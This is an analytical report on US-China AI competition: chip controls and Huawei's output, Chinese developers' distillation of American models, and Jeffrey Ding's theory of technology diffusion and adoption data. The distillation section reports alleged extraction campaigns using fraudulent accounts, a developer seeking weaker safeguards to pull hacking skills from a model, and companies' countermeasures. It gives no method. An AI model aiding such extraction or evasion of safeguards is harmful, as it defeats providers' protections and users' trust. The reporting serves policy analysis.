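About a third of the chips use foreign memory, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile of it to run out this year. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Futurum's *Escape Velocity* puts Chinese HBM one generation behind, while Epoch AI puts it two behind. But Huawei's immediate problem is getting enough HBM, which a more modern design wouldn't solve.

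The two sides are partly describing different controls. The ban on buying chips gives Huawei customers, while the restrictions on chipmaking equipment and memory keep it from supplying them all. Huawei can therefore nearly double its production in a year without narrowing the gap with Nvidia. The argument that controls speed up Chinese chipmaking is strongest against a policy that bans chips but fails to keep out chipmaking equipment, because Huawei then has both the demand and the means to meet it.

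The AI Futures Project expects China to make significant numbers of its own AI chips in the early 2030s if enforcement stays mediocre, and to become fully independent in the late 2030s if enforcement is strict. Both dates fall after 2028, so whether the delay is worthwhile depends on when transformative AI arrives. Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for learning whether Huawei's systems can sustain long training runs. Chan's test is how well a Chinese model trained entirely on Chinese chips performs. If GLM-5.5 or the next DeepSeek model is trained that way and performs within a few months of the American frontier, a ban on foreign chips will be worth much less than the production figures suggest.

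## How Chinese developers keep up: distillation and other borrowing

The leading American AI companies have about 16 times as much computing power as their Chinese rivals, yet Chinese models are only about six months behind. The Institute for Progress estimates, according to ChinaTalk, that the advantage in computing power alone should put the Americans about 13 months ahead, and that Chinese developers make up about 6.5 of those months by distilling American models. Both estimates are much less certain than such specific figures suggest.

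### The lag that the chip gap implies

Turning a ratio of chips into a lag in months requires a figure for how fast developers' resources grow. The relevant quantity is effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by how efficiently a developer uses it. Better algorithms and better training data raise it without a single new chip. Suppose that capability depends only on effective compute, that a Chinese developer always has a sixteenth as much as an American one, and that both grow at the same rate. If that rate is 16-fold a year, the Chinese developer reaches today's American level in exactly twelve months. For other rates:

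lag in months = 12 × ln(compute ratio) / ln(yearly growth of effective compute)

The formula is only an illustration, but it shows how much depends on the growth rate:

| Yearly growth of effective compute | Lag implied by a 16-fold ratio | Left to explain if the real lag is 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 21 months | 15 months |
| 15-fold | 12 months | 6 months |
| 30-fold | 10 months | 4 months |

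The Institute instead started from how capability has risen with computing power in the past. In the formula, its 13 months correspond to growth of about 13-fold a year. It separately estimated, partly from experiments with DeepSeek's R1 model, that distillation recovers 6.5 months of the lead. That leaves 6.5 months, almost exactly the observed gap. The match doesn't confirm the estimates, because at fivefold growth the same subtraction would leave 14 months, and nobody knows the growth rate precisely enough to rule that out.

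Some estimates of algorithmic progress are very high. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a Californian institute that works on AI risk, measures how quickly the computing power needed to match an older model falls. Depending on how the data are averaged, it falls 16-fold or 60-fold a year. At 60-fold, the lag would be only eight months even if nobody bought more chips, so little of the catch-up would be left to attribute to distillation. But these figures may already include distillation, because training on an older model's outputs is one way to match it with less computing power. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, relaxing some assumptions could change some estimates of software progress by close to a factor of ten.

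The lag also depends on which ratio is used. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* puts the American advantage in chips over China at fivefold, which implies a lag of seven and a half months without distillation if growth is 13-fold a year. But Chinese companies don't currently pool their chips, so the ratio between companies is the better guide. Because the lag grows with the logarithm of the ratio, each doubling of the American advantage adds only about three months, which is one reason such a large advantage in chips gives such a short lead.

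The Institute's later figures don't fit its earlier ones very well. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) put the advantage in computing power at tenfold and the lead at about eight months, and say that countering distillation could add about seven more. That makes 15 months, whereas the earlier figures gave 13 months from a larger computing advantage. The seven months come from an unnamed "US industry estimate", and the American industry has an obvious interest in the answer. Khan also supplied the estimate in Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* that the gap could almost double without distillation. All three estimates reflect one group's view and should not count as independent.

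### How distillation works

Distillation is old by the standards of the field. Toner (2026), in written testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, cites a 2015 paper on it by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean. Engineers call the stronger model the teacher and the model being trained the student. The developer sends the teacher many prompts, saves the answers, and trains the student to produce similar ones.

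This saves money because the student avoids most of the cost of the teacher's trial and error. An American developer at the frontier has no better model to learn from, so its own model has to attempt hard problems many times. If one attempt in 200 succeeds (an invented figure), the developer has paid for 199 failures, whereas the student can train on the finished solution.

Developers can do more with a stronger model than copy its answers. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), lists four uses: the stronger model (the teacher) can write new training examples for the weaker one (the student), supply step-by-step reasoning, remove errors from existing data, or grade the student's own attempts. Simple arithmetic is easy to grade, but it takes a very capable model to judge whether a large program still works after being rewritten in another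 language.

Distillation still requires chips. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that the result depends on the computing power available to train the student as well as on the number of outputs collected. Fist and colleagues point out that small students learn less from a large teacher, so export controls that keep Chinese models small also limit what they can gain from American ones. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit that builds open models, says that reasoning well across many kinds of task usually requires large-scale trial and error by the student itself.

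Distillation also takes time. A developer has to wait for access to the teacher model, then collect the data and train on it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) uses three months as an example of how long a training run might last. These delays may partly explain why, in Epoch AI's data since 2023, Chinese models have never been less than four months behind leading US models.

### What Anthropic says it has found

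In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026). MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of them, mostly on coding by agents. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Lambert estimated that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. By comparison, the worked examples DeepSeek used to train R1 contained about 6.4 billion tokens, according to an Epoch AI estimate that CNAS cites.

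Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, gave much larger figures. The last column below divides each total by the length of the period:

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges, according to Anthropic | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
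| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

The September total is about 190 million exchanges. In a June letter to two senators, Anthropic had accused Alibaba of generating 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. The two figures partly overlap, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* quotes the June letter. Anthropic also accused SenseTime of buying transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax of running a resale service through a shell company to collect them. It said it had seen no attempts on its Mythos models, which it doesn't offer to the general public.

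Outsiders can't check these counts, and some of the exchanges in them weren't training examples. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, and Moonshot's customers received Claude's answers thinking they came from Kimi. If true, this is a serious breach of the customers' trust. The companies allegedly saved some of these exchanges for training, but others may have been only a way to serve customers. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean data. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its research infrastructure, which is an everyday use for Anthropic's paying customers.

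Other evidence also suggests that distillation is common. OpenAI and Google have reported similar campaigns. Chinese models sometimes identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT, although they could also have picked that up from chatbot conversations posted online. Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, has said that Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts". Several leading Chinese developers deny that distillation explains their progress, according to Tom's Hardware. La Nouvelle Tribune's *États-Unis ou Chine* (2026) reports that Beijing has in turn accused American companies of copying Chinese models and threatened trade retaliation. It is reasonable to believe that distillation happens on a large scale while doubting any particular count.

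The September figures also undermine a popular explanation of who distils, because Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, tops Anthropic's list by a wide margin. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argued that independent start-ups distil because they are desperate for good data, while developers inside large technology companies can draw on data from the rest of the business. Chan likewise told Congress that start-ups in particular are short of computing power.

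### How many months distillation saves

The best public experiments come from DeepSeek, which trained several smaller Qwen models on the outputs of R1. Epoch AI compares the scores, in per cent:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME (school mathematics contest) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8 | 71.5 |
| Student, largest | 32 billion | 72.6 | 62.1 |
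| Student | 14 billion | 69.7 | 59.1 |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5 | 49.1 |
| Student, smallest | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 33.8 |

The largest student comes close to its teacher, unlike the smallest. How much computing power distillation saves depends heavily on the test. Epoch AI found that it cut the pre-training needed for a given score by a factor of several in science and by a factor of hundreds or more in one set of mathematics problems. A developer that cares only about mathematics contests can therefore save far more than one whose model has to be good at everything. The Allen Institute's Olmo 3, whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size on several tests with a sixth of the training data. Epoch AI treats that as an upper bound on what distillation contributed. Its overall guess, which it calls weak, is that distillation makes computing power go several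 times further but doesn't make up for a tenfold shortage.

This is consistent with the Institute for Progress estimate. If each chip did four times as much work, which is well within the estimate's "several times", a 16-fold disadvantage would shrink to fourfold. Under the formula, that would halve the lag, because ln 4 is half of ln 16. But both estimates draw on the R1 experiments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had separate sources. In those experiments, DeepSeek was distilling its own model and could see all of R1's reasoning, while American companies try to hide their models' reasoning. The experiments may therefore exaggerate what a Chinese developer can gain from distilling Claude.

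A better experiment would train a frontier-sized Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, but that would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Test scores are also inconclusive. Chinese models do relatively well at coding and worse on abstract puzzles, and CNAS concedes that this could equally be because coding is easier to distil or because Chinese developers work hardest on the skills that customers pay for. CNAS argues that such competitive companies would be making "a remarkable strategic error" if distillation brought them nothing. That is a good reason to think distillation helps, but it gives little indication of how many months it saves.

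There are also reasons to think 6.5 months is too high. The ChinaTalk analysis estimates that the true American lead is about two months longer than the measured one, because American companies hold finished models back. That would make the lead about nine months. If computing power alone implies a lead of 13 months, all forms of borrowing together save only four, though the same analysis suggests they may save more than 6.5. The exchanges that Anthropic reported also rose from 16 million in February to about 190 million in September, while the gap stayed at around half a year. Better detection could explain much of the rise, and faster American progress could have hidden the benefit, but the gap plainly doesn't shrink in proportion to the volume of data. Overall, the evidence seems to support a saving of three to seven months.

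### Original Chinese work

Chinese developers have made much of their progress on their own. More than half of the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin, judging by papers at NeurIPS, the field's main conference, although many of them work in America. DeepSeek invented widely admired techniques that make models cheaper to train and run. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called Moonshot's Kimi K3 a genuinely capable model when it was released in July. Ball now works at OpenAI, a competitor of Moonshot, so he had no commercial reason to exaggerate the model's quality.

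But good Chinese research doesn't by itself explain why the gap is shorter than the difference in chips implies. Chinese developers would also have to find efficiencies faster than American ones, or keep them secret. Epoch AI doubts that they find them faster, for much the same reason as Anthropic. Testing new ideas takes chips, and experiments use most of an AI company's computing power. Nor does DeepSeek keep its methods secret. It publishes them, so American companies can adopt them too.

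Unlike a new algorithm, distillation helps only the side that is behind. Epoch AI suggests that most software progress may come from better data, which a stronger model's answers provide. Original work allows Chinese developers to build excellent models at all, and borrowing probably accounts for a large part of their unexpectedly short lag behind US developers.

### Other ways to follow closely

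ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", from cycling, where a rider saves energy by following close behind another. Distillation is one of several ways a developer in second place can save resources. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese plan to "fast follow", using smuggled chips and borrowed American advances to keep the gap to one or two years until Chinese chip production catches up, though the actual gap is already shorter than that.

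The easiest thing to borrow is the knowledge that something is possible. Within months of OpenAI releasing o1, the first model that reasoned at length before answering, several other developers had their own versions. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the computing power that went into o1, though its figure for o1 is a guess. Earlier, a small academic team had come close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's model of protein structure, seven months after its release and with limited public information. Ideas also spread in both directions between the US and China through papers, blog posts and conversation. But Chinese companies such as MiniMax and Zhipu still spend more on experiments than on their final training runs, which they wouldn't need to do if they could copy other developers' results.

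A follower can also save money by waiting to buy training material. AI companies pay specialist suppliers for expert-written data and for practice environments, such as a simulated office where a model learns to use software. The suppliers often sell the same material more widely some months later, for far less. ChinaTalk gives a hypothetical example of two identical developers, one of which waits, pays a tenth of the price for the same training, and can spend the savings on something else. There is little public information about what Chinese developers actually pay. CNAS thinks that China's own suppliers are underdeveloped, which would be another reason to rely on distillation.

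Researchers who change employers take unpublished knowledge with them. This probably helps China less than people assume, because the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there, according to Epoch AI. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that more and more of China's top graduates now stay in China to work. That strengthens Chinese companies, but graduates who never worked in an American laboratory can't bring them unpublished knowledge from one.

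Theft could have the largest effect, because a thief who copies the weights gets the model itself, while distillation provides only a sample of its behaviour. Fist and colleagues write that well-resourced state-backed hackers can already steal weights and that AI companies can't currently prevent it, though they don't report a Chinese theft. A successful theft would close almost all of the gap at once. The gap would reopen with the next American release, unless the thief could use the stolen model to speed up its own research.

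### The new defences

Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and use automatic filters to detect attempts to extract it. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%. OpenAI says its own testers used to recover hidden reasoning in 54% of attempts and now do so in under 1%. Both companies are assessing their own products, and Anthropic itself expects attackers to find ways around its safeguards. Hindustan Times reports that these safeguards might cost Anthropic 5–7% of its revenue, which suggests how much it had been earning from the traffic it now blocks.

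Even a large cut in the number of exchanges can leave a lot of data. A 90% cut from 190 million leaves 19 million, more than Anthropic reported in February. A 99% cut leaves 1.9 million, which at Lambert's rate would be roughly 20 to 50 billion tokens, several times the size of R1's set of worked examples. Without the reasoning, each exchange is less useful for training. But in coding, customers must receive the finished code they pay for, and a developer can test whether it runs. Hiding the reasoning therefore protects coding ability less than it protects skill at mathematics. Safeguards also vary between companies. According to Anthropic, Zhipu gave up trying to extract hacking skills from Claude Fable and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, because it judged their safeguards to be weaker.

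If the defences hold, the gap should widen, but slowly. Even if Chinese progress stopped, the gap would grow by only one month per month, so it couldn't widen by six months before spring 2027. The November rule on renting chips abroad makes the defences' effect harder to isolate, because it should slow many of the same companies. DeepSeek may be the most informative case. It is moving to Huawei's chips, so the rental rule should affect it less than Moonshot or Alibaba. Tom's Hardware also cites a report that DeepSeek is already struggling with the hidden reasoning. If it falls behind as much as the others do, distillation was probably helping Chinese developers a good deal.

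### Ordinary practice and adversarial distillation

Scholars in Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) object that Washington is treating a widely accepted industry technique as theft and a threat to national security. Tian Feng, who formerly ran a research institute at SenseTime, makes a similar point to Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, an article in the state newspaper Global Times. He accuses Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". (Three months later, Anthropic named SenseTime among the distillers.)

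They are right that distillation is a standard technique. OpenAI sells tools for distilling its models, and companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones. But the accusation concerns false identities, stolen payment details and the use of a service against its owner's terms. CNAS defines adversarial distillation as unauthorised distillation that benefits a foreign adversary or a company under its jurisdiction. An American start-up that did the same thing would fall outside this definition.

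The distinction matters for proposed laws. In April 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed a bill to identify and punish foreign developers that extract American models' capabilities without permission. A rule aimed at fraudulent accounts would not affect ordinary research, but a broad rule against training on another model's outputs could also restrict academics and non-profits who use distillation openly. These include the American developers of open-weight models whom Washington wants to compete with Chinese developers.

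## How long a new technology takes to change an economy

A six-month lead in models matters little if a country's economy takes forty years to adopt them. Ding bases his doubts about Anthropic's deadline on the history of three industrial revolutions in his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that the most widely useful technologies took decades to raise productivity, and that the country that spread them furthest gained the most, whether or not it had invented them.

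### How a general-purpose technology spreads

Economists call the steam engine, electricity and the computer general-purpose technologies. Ding told The Wire China that such technologies have three characteristics: they keep improving for a long time, they have uses in many industries, and they pay off fully only when those industries change too. Electric cars don't qualify because they have only one use. AI may transform how companies make cars, though it gains little from better cars.

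His theory has four steps:

1. Inventors make a breakthrough and companies find the first practical uses, often in several countries at about the same time.
2. Other inventors develop the complementary technologies, while schools and universities train people to apply the new technology to particular jobs.
3. Companies in other industries adopt it and reorganise their work around it.
4. Productivity rises across the economy. The country that has spread the technology furthest grows faster than its rivals, for long enough to overtake them or stay ahead.

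In EIG's interview *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (2024), Ding illustrates the third step with the electrification of factories. Factory owners first replaced the central steam engine with an electric motor but kept the shafts and belts that carried its power to the machines, which brought little benefit. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and changed the layout of the factory. The owners also needed power stations and better turbines, which other people had to build. American cities got their first power stations in the early 1880s, and factory productivity surged in the 1920s. Ding told ChinaTalk that revolutionary technologies have often taken four or five decades to have the expected effect.

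In the second step, Ding gives most of the credit to "ordinary engineers, not heroic inventors". A new engineering discipline turns the tricks of a few experts into standard methods that an average graduate can learn, as mechanical engineering did for machines and computer science did for computers. One of his examples is Yuan Wenkai, who graduated from an ordinary vocational school and runs an automated warehouse for a logistics company controlled by Alibaba. In Kuo (2025), *Is China Gaining Ground in Technology Diffusion?*, Ding says that leadership depends less on how brilliant a country's Silicon Valley is than on how well it is connected to places like Iowa City.

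The theory is about long-run economic growth. In his Senate testimony, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* (2023), Ding acknowledged that the theory was less relevant to other sources of national power, including military power.

### The rival theory

Ding argues against leading-sector theory, which holds that a country becomes dominant through "a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors", in the words of the political scientist Daniel Drezner (quoted in Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony*). A review of Ding's book, IMF (2024), associates the theory with popular historians such as Paul Kennedy.

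In this mechanism, the country is like a company with a new smartphone. The company exports the phone at monopoly prices until others can copy it, and invests the profits in further growth. A government that believes this will try to make the next breakthrough at home and keep it from leaking abroad. Ding thinks American chip controls reflect this belief, but Anthropic's argument for them doesn't depend on export profits, because Anthropic expects the models themselves to give their owners power.

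The two theories often predict the same winner, because countries that invent a technology tend to be good at using it. They are easier to tell apart in cases where one country led in the new industries and another was better at spreading the general-purpose technology.

### Britain, America and Japan

| Period | Leader in the new industries | What spread furthest in the winning country, according to Ding | Outcome |
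|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1840 | Britain, in cotton textiles | Iron machinery | Britain becomes the leading economy |
| 1870–1914 | Germany, in chemicals | Machine tools and interchangeable parts | The United States overtakes Britain |
| 1960–2000 | Japan, in consumer electronics | Computers | The United States stays ahead |

The British case is the least decisive because Britain led in both cotton and machinery, so Ding has to show that machinery mattered more. He points out that France also produced many of the major inventions, but that British workers, on average, understood applied mechanics better. Many learned it at night lectures in mechanics' institutes.

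In the second case, Germany led in chemistry research and the United States led in precision manufacturing. American chemistry students went to Germany for their doctorates, but American manufacturers had machine tools precise enough to make identical parts, so the owner of a broken rifle could replace one piece instead of the whole gun. The method spread to sewing machines, bicycles and many other products, and state-supported universities across the country trained mechanical engineers to use it. Electricity, the standard example of a slow technology, arrived too late to explain much of America's rise before 1914.

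Japan is the best test, because leading-sector theory suggests it should have overtaken the United States. By the 1980s it dominated consumer electronics and made key components for semiconductors. According to Ding, it had come within 5% of the American level in productivity (EIG interview), 10% in total factor productivity (ChinaTalk) and 15% in income per person (a later reply to critics). Total factor productivity is output relative to all the labour and capital used. Then Japan's growth stalled. Ding thinks this was because computers spread more slowly there, especially in services. The education ministry tried to control the software curriculum centrally and concentrated on a few excellent universities, while American universities could create their own courses and American companies could hire foreign programmers.

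The Soviet Union also invented technologies without using them widely. It launched the first satellite, and by 1970 it spent a larger share of its national product on research than any other country. But small and medium-sized enterprises had little reason to adopt new technologies because planners set their production targets.

### Objections to the history

Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025) reviewed Jeffrey Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* in the journal *Asia Policy*. The reviewers, four political scientists and a historian, broadly agreed that others have paid too much attention to invention, but they were less sure that Ding had explained which countries win.

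David Kang thinks Japan was too small to become the largest economy. He puts its population in the 1990s at about a third of America's, so Japan would have needed three times America's income per person to match its total output. Ding replies that the population was about half and that Japan's economy peaked at 71% of America's, which made it a serious challenger. Ding's population figure is closer, but even at half the population, Japan would have needed twice America's income per person, so we don't need computers to explain why it fell short.

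Japan shows that a country can dominate new industries and still fall behind, which is evidence against leading-sector theory. It is weaker evidence for Ding's own theory, because the slow spread of computers was only one of several things that went wrong in Japan at once. Ding told ChinaTalk that fiscal and monetary policy also contributed to the productivity slowdown.

Kang adds that China, with four times America's population, needs only a quarter of America's income per person to match the size of its economy. He cites a figure from Ding's own book, in which rising total factor productivity accounts for 78% of China's growth from 1978 to 2007. That could mean China is good at absorbing technology. But its productivity growth has since slowed sharply, from 2.8% a year in the decade before the global financial crisis to 0.7% from 2009 to 2018, according to *China's AI Implementation Gap*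 (Ding 2024).

Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen raise a more basic problem: Ding doesn't specify in advance what a good training system looks like. Its form has ranged from night lectures in one century to computer science degrees in another. If the only evidence that a system was good is that the technology spread, the explanation is circular. Ding answers that the institutions change but always widen the supply of engineering skill. That helps a historian more than a forecaster, who has to judge beforehand which of two systems will do this better.

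The historian Victor Seow asks who decides what counts as successful adoption. Technical systems can look impressive in official statistics but work badly in practice. The same concern applies to comparisons of Chinese and American AI adoption, because governments and companies like to report large numbers.

Drezner objects that nobody can reliably identify a general-purpose technology in advance. A little over twenty years ago, many people expected nanotechnology to be one. Ding has some early indicators for AI. For example, patents that cite machine learning come from a wider range of fields than patents that cite biotechnology. The objection also matters less to the dispute between Anthropic and Ding, because both expect AI to have uses almost everywhere but disagree about how long that will take.

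Ding writes in ChinAI that his book confirmed slow timelines for the spread of more than ten general-purpose technologies. That finding is better supported than his claim that broad engineering education determines which country benefits, because the evidence for the education claim comes from three national rivalries.

### Why AI might spread slowly

The best-known argument that AI will follow the historical pattern is "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They distinguish between four things that move at different speeds: better AI methods, products that use them, people's adoption of those products, and the wider changes in organisations and laws needed to benefit from them. A company can release a much better model every few months, but a hospital still has to check that it is safe for its own patients, decide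 who is responsible for mistakes and retrain its staff. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's large economic effects to take decades.

People may also resist a new technology. ChinaTalk's host, Jordan Schneider, read Ding a passage by the historian Elting Morison about the switch from iron to steel in the 1850s. The technology was ready, but it threatened the skills and hierarchy that gave ironworkers their security. To them the new steel converter looked like "some catapult leveled against a walled town". A general-purpose technology has to overcome this kind of resistance in nearly every industry.

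Ding's recent evidence, the OpenAI experiment with AI-written software, resembles the electric factory. AI could write the code, as a motor could turn the shafts, but the engineers still had to redesign their jobs around it. The experiment also suggests that reorganisation can be quick. Coding agents good enough for such a project had existed for only a year or so, and the team evidently found a way to stop the Friday clean-ups, which Ding says lasted "for a time". A regulated bank with 50,000 employees would need longer.

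### Why AI might break the pattern

AI runs on phones and computers that people already own, while electricity required power stations and wiring, and each household or company that wanted a computer had to buy one. A developer that improves a model can also upgrade all its customers at once, whereas a factory owner who wanted a better motor had to buy and install it. Schneider adds that AI has a national market and a large venture capital industry behind it from the start, and that investors already expect enormous gains.

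But the most serious challenge to Ding's theory is that AI may do some of the work of integrating itself. An AI agent can write the software that connects it to a company's records, explain a new procedure to the staff and test whether the result works, whereas an electric motor could not rewire a factory or train electricians. Wei and Solingen ask whether AI might be unique because it replaces workers quickly and spreads by replicating itself. If so, the second step of Ding's theory, the slow accumulation of human skill, could become much shorter.

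In the EIG interview, Ding answered that commercial use would be messier because people would still have to deploy the systems, monitor them and reorganise around them. He also conceded that AI might require communication and creativity more than engineering skills. He called the idea of a sudden takeoff reasonable, compared all forecasters to monkeys throwing darts, and said he wanted debates to include both views.

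That was in December 2024. By May 2026, AI agents had become far better at integration, but he was calling Anthropic's assumption of rapid spread unfounded. His estimate also seems to have shortened. In 2024 he expected AI to take "multiple decades" to affect the economy. In 2026 he suggested ten years or more and described this as closer to the historical pattern. Even counting from the deep-learning breakthroughs of 2012, an effect in 2036 would have taken 24 years, about half the time he gives for earlier technologies.

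### From access to productivity

Both sides can find support in the data because "adoption" can refer to several different stages:

| Stage | Electricity in factories | AI in companies |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Power stations and wiring | An account on an existing device |
| Regular use | A motor turns the old shafts | Staff use a model for code, drafts and searches |
| Reorganisation | Each machine gets its own motor, in a new layout | Managers change jobs, checks and responsibilities |
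| Measured productivity | A surge about forty years after the first power stations | Larger output for each hour of work |

People have gained access to AI at record speed. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's release. Personal computers took three years to reach 20%. But a computer cost far more than a free chatbot, and many people who tried a chatbot barely used it. Based on the survey, AI assisted an estimated 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Ding also distinguishes experimenting with AI from using it regularly, citing an April 2024 poll in which 7% of Americans used ChatGPT daily.

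A rough formula connects use with productivity:

productivity gain ≈ share of working hours in which people use AI × share of that time saved

If AI saves a quarter of the time, the survey's figures imply a gain of about 0.1% to 0.9%. To reach 10% with the same saving, people would have to use AI for 40% of their working hours. If agents did the whole task, saving nearly all the time, 10% of hours would be enough. Results from the chatbots of 2024 may therefore be a poor guide to the agents of 2026. This calculation leaves out the time spent checking the agents' work, which lowers the gain. It also leaves out any benefit from reorganising work, the source of most of electricity's benefit.

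Official statistics can be slow to show a new technology's effect on the economy. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and the productivity boom came in the 1990s. So if the economy did not grow rapidly in 2027, that would not show that AI had failed.

The lag will probably vary widely between industries. A software company can test an agent's code in minutes and change its own procedures, so it might reorganise within a few years. A hospital or an electricity grid will probably take longer, because its equipment is expensive, its regulation is strict and its mistakes can kill people. In Anthropic's good scenario for 2028, AI is transforming both finance and healthcare, but finance seems much more likely to come close to that by then. AI will probably have a large effect on the whole economy in less time than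 the four or five decades in Ding's history, but two years would be extraordinarily fast.

### China's diffusion deficit

Ding also concluded from his theory that the United States is better placed than China to benefit from AI, because China is weak at spreading what it invents (its "diffusion deficit").

His main evidence comes from the 2020 edition of the Global Innovation Index, which ranks countries on many indicators. He sorted some of them into two groups. Innovation included the quality of a country's top three universities and the research spending of its top three companies. Diffusion included the strength of links between companies and universities. He then averaged each country's ranks, so lower numbers are better:

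| | Innovation | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| China | 13.8 | 47.2 |
| United States | 11.9 | 26.9 |

China ranked almost level with the United States on innovation but about 20 places behind on diffusion. The United States also ranked lower on diffusion than on innovation, but its drop was less than half of China's. Average ranks are a crude measure because they don't show whether two countries with adjacent ranks are nearly equal or far apart, and another researcher might have sorted the indicators differently. Ding published the full analysis in *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (2024).

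His Senate testimony gives several other comparisons:

| Indicator | Date | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to and use of digital technology, world rank | 2017 report | 83rd | 16th |
| Companies using cloud computing | 2018 | Less than half the American rate | Over 85% |
| AI papers with authors from both universities and companies | 2015–2019 | Less than half the American number | Most in the world |
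| Universities with a researcher published at a leading AI conference | 2020–2021 | 29 | 159 |

The last indicator is a strange choice because Ding uses it to estimate how many universities can train average AI engineers, but it counts those that publish research, and he elsewhere treats publishing as a sign of innovation. Cloud computing is more relevant, since many companies use AI through the cloud.

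All these figures are from before ChatGPT, and the newest is about five years old. Ding still relies on them. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (2024) repeats his conclusion, and his essay on China's implementation gap reuses the 2017 ranking and the 2018 cloud figures. In May 2026 he wrote that China's cloud adoption rate "is half the U.S.'s rate", without giving a year for the figure, and that his research "thoroughly debunks" the claim that China would win on adoption. The data can show that China had a deficit shortly before generative AI arrived, but they are too old to debunk that claim.

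The implementation essay adds newer reasons to expect slow adoption in China. A Chinese technology publication reported in 2023 that many companies weren't really using large models, partly because adapting them cost too much. Censorship rules made it harder to release chatbots, state-owned companies worried about putting data in the cloud, and a government ministry estimated that China was short of five million AI workers. But Ding points out that the gap between invention and use is not unique to China.

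His testimony is out of date on the quality of Chinese models. It quoted his earlier judgement that China trailed by "years, not months" in language models, but the lag is now about six months. This doesn't refute his theory. If adoption has not kept up with the better models, China's diffusion deficit has grown.

Part of the deficit may reflect income. Ding told The Wire China that richer countries generally adopt technologies faster because their companies can afford them. A small company in inland China may be unable to afford expensive industrial software, but it might be able to afford a cheap Chinese AI model. Some technologies have also spread very quickly in China. High-speed rail spread because the state was willing to pay for it, and mobile payments spread because few people had credit cards.

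AI that does its own integration could undermine both this conclusion and Ding's timeline. He thinks the United States has the advantage because it can train more ordinary engineers who know how to apply AI. If models can do much of that work, AI will spread faster in both countries, and China's shortage of such engineers will hold it back less.

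## Which country uses AI more

Ding's figures on Chinese adoption predate ChatGPT. Newer surveys and counts of AI users contradict one another. One survey put China 18 percentage points ahead, and another found the two countries level. A third estimate, which covers whole populations, found that the share of people using AI was nearly twice as high in the United States as in China.

In July 2024, the American analytics software company SAS reported in *China leads world in GenAI usage while US leads in full implementation* that 83% of Chinese organisations used generative AI, compared with 65% of American ones. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* compares this with a McKinsey survey and a Microsoft estimate, and concludes that it is unclear whether China leads in adoption at all. Microsoft has since updated its estimate in *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights*.

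| Source | Period | People covered | What counts as use | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAS | July 2024 | Business decision-makers | Their organisation uses generative AI | 83% | 65% |
| McKinsey, cited by CSIS | March 2025 | Survey respondents in Greater China and North America | Regular use at work, apparently their own | 56% | 57% |
| Microsoft | First half of 2025 | Everyone aged 15–64 | Any use of a generative AI product | 15.4% | 26.3% |
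| Microsoft | Second half of 2025 | Everyone aged 15–64 | Any use of a generative AI product | 16.3% | 28.3% |
| Microsoft | First quarter of 2026 | Everyone aged 15–64 | Any use of a generative AI product | 16.4% | 31.3% |

### Asking companies

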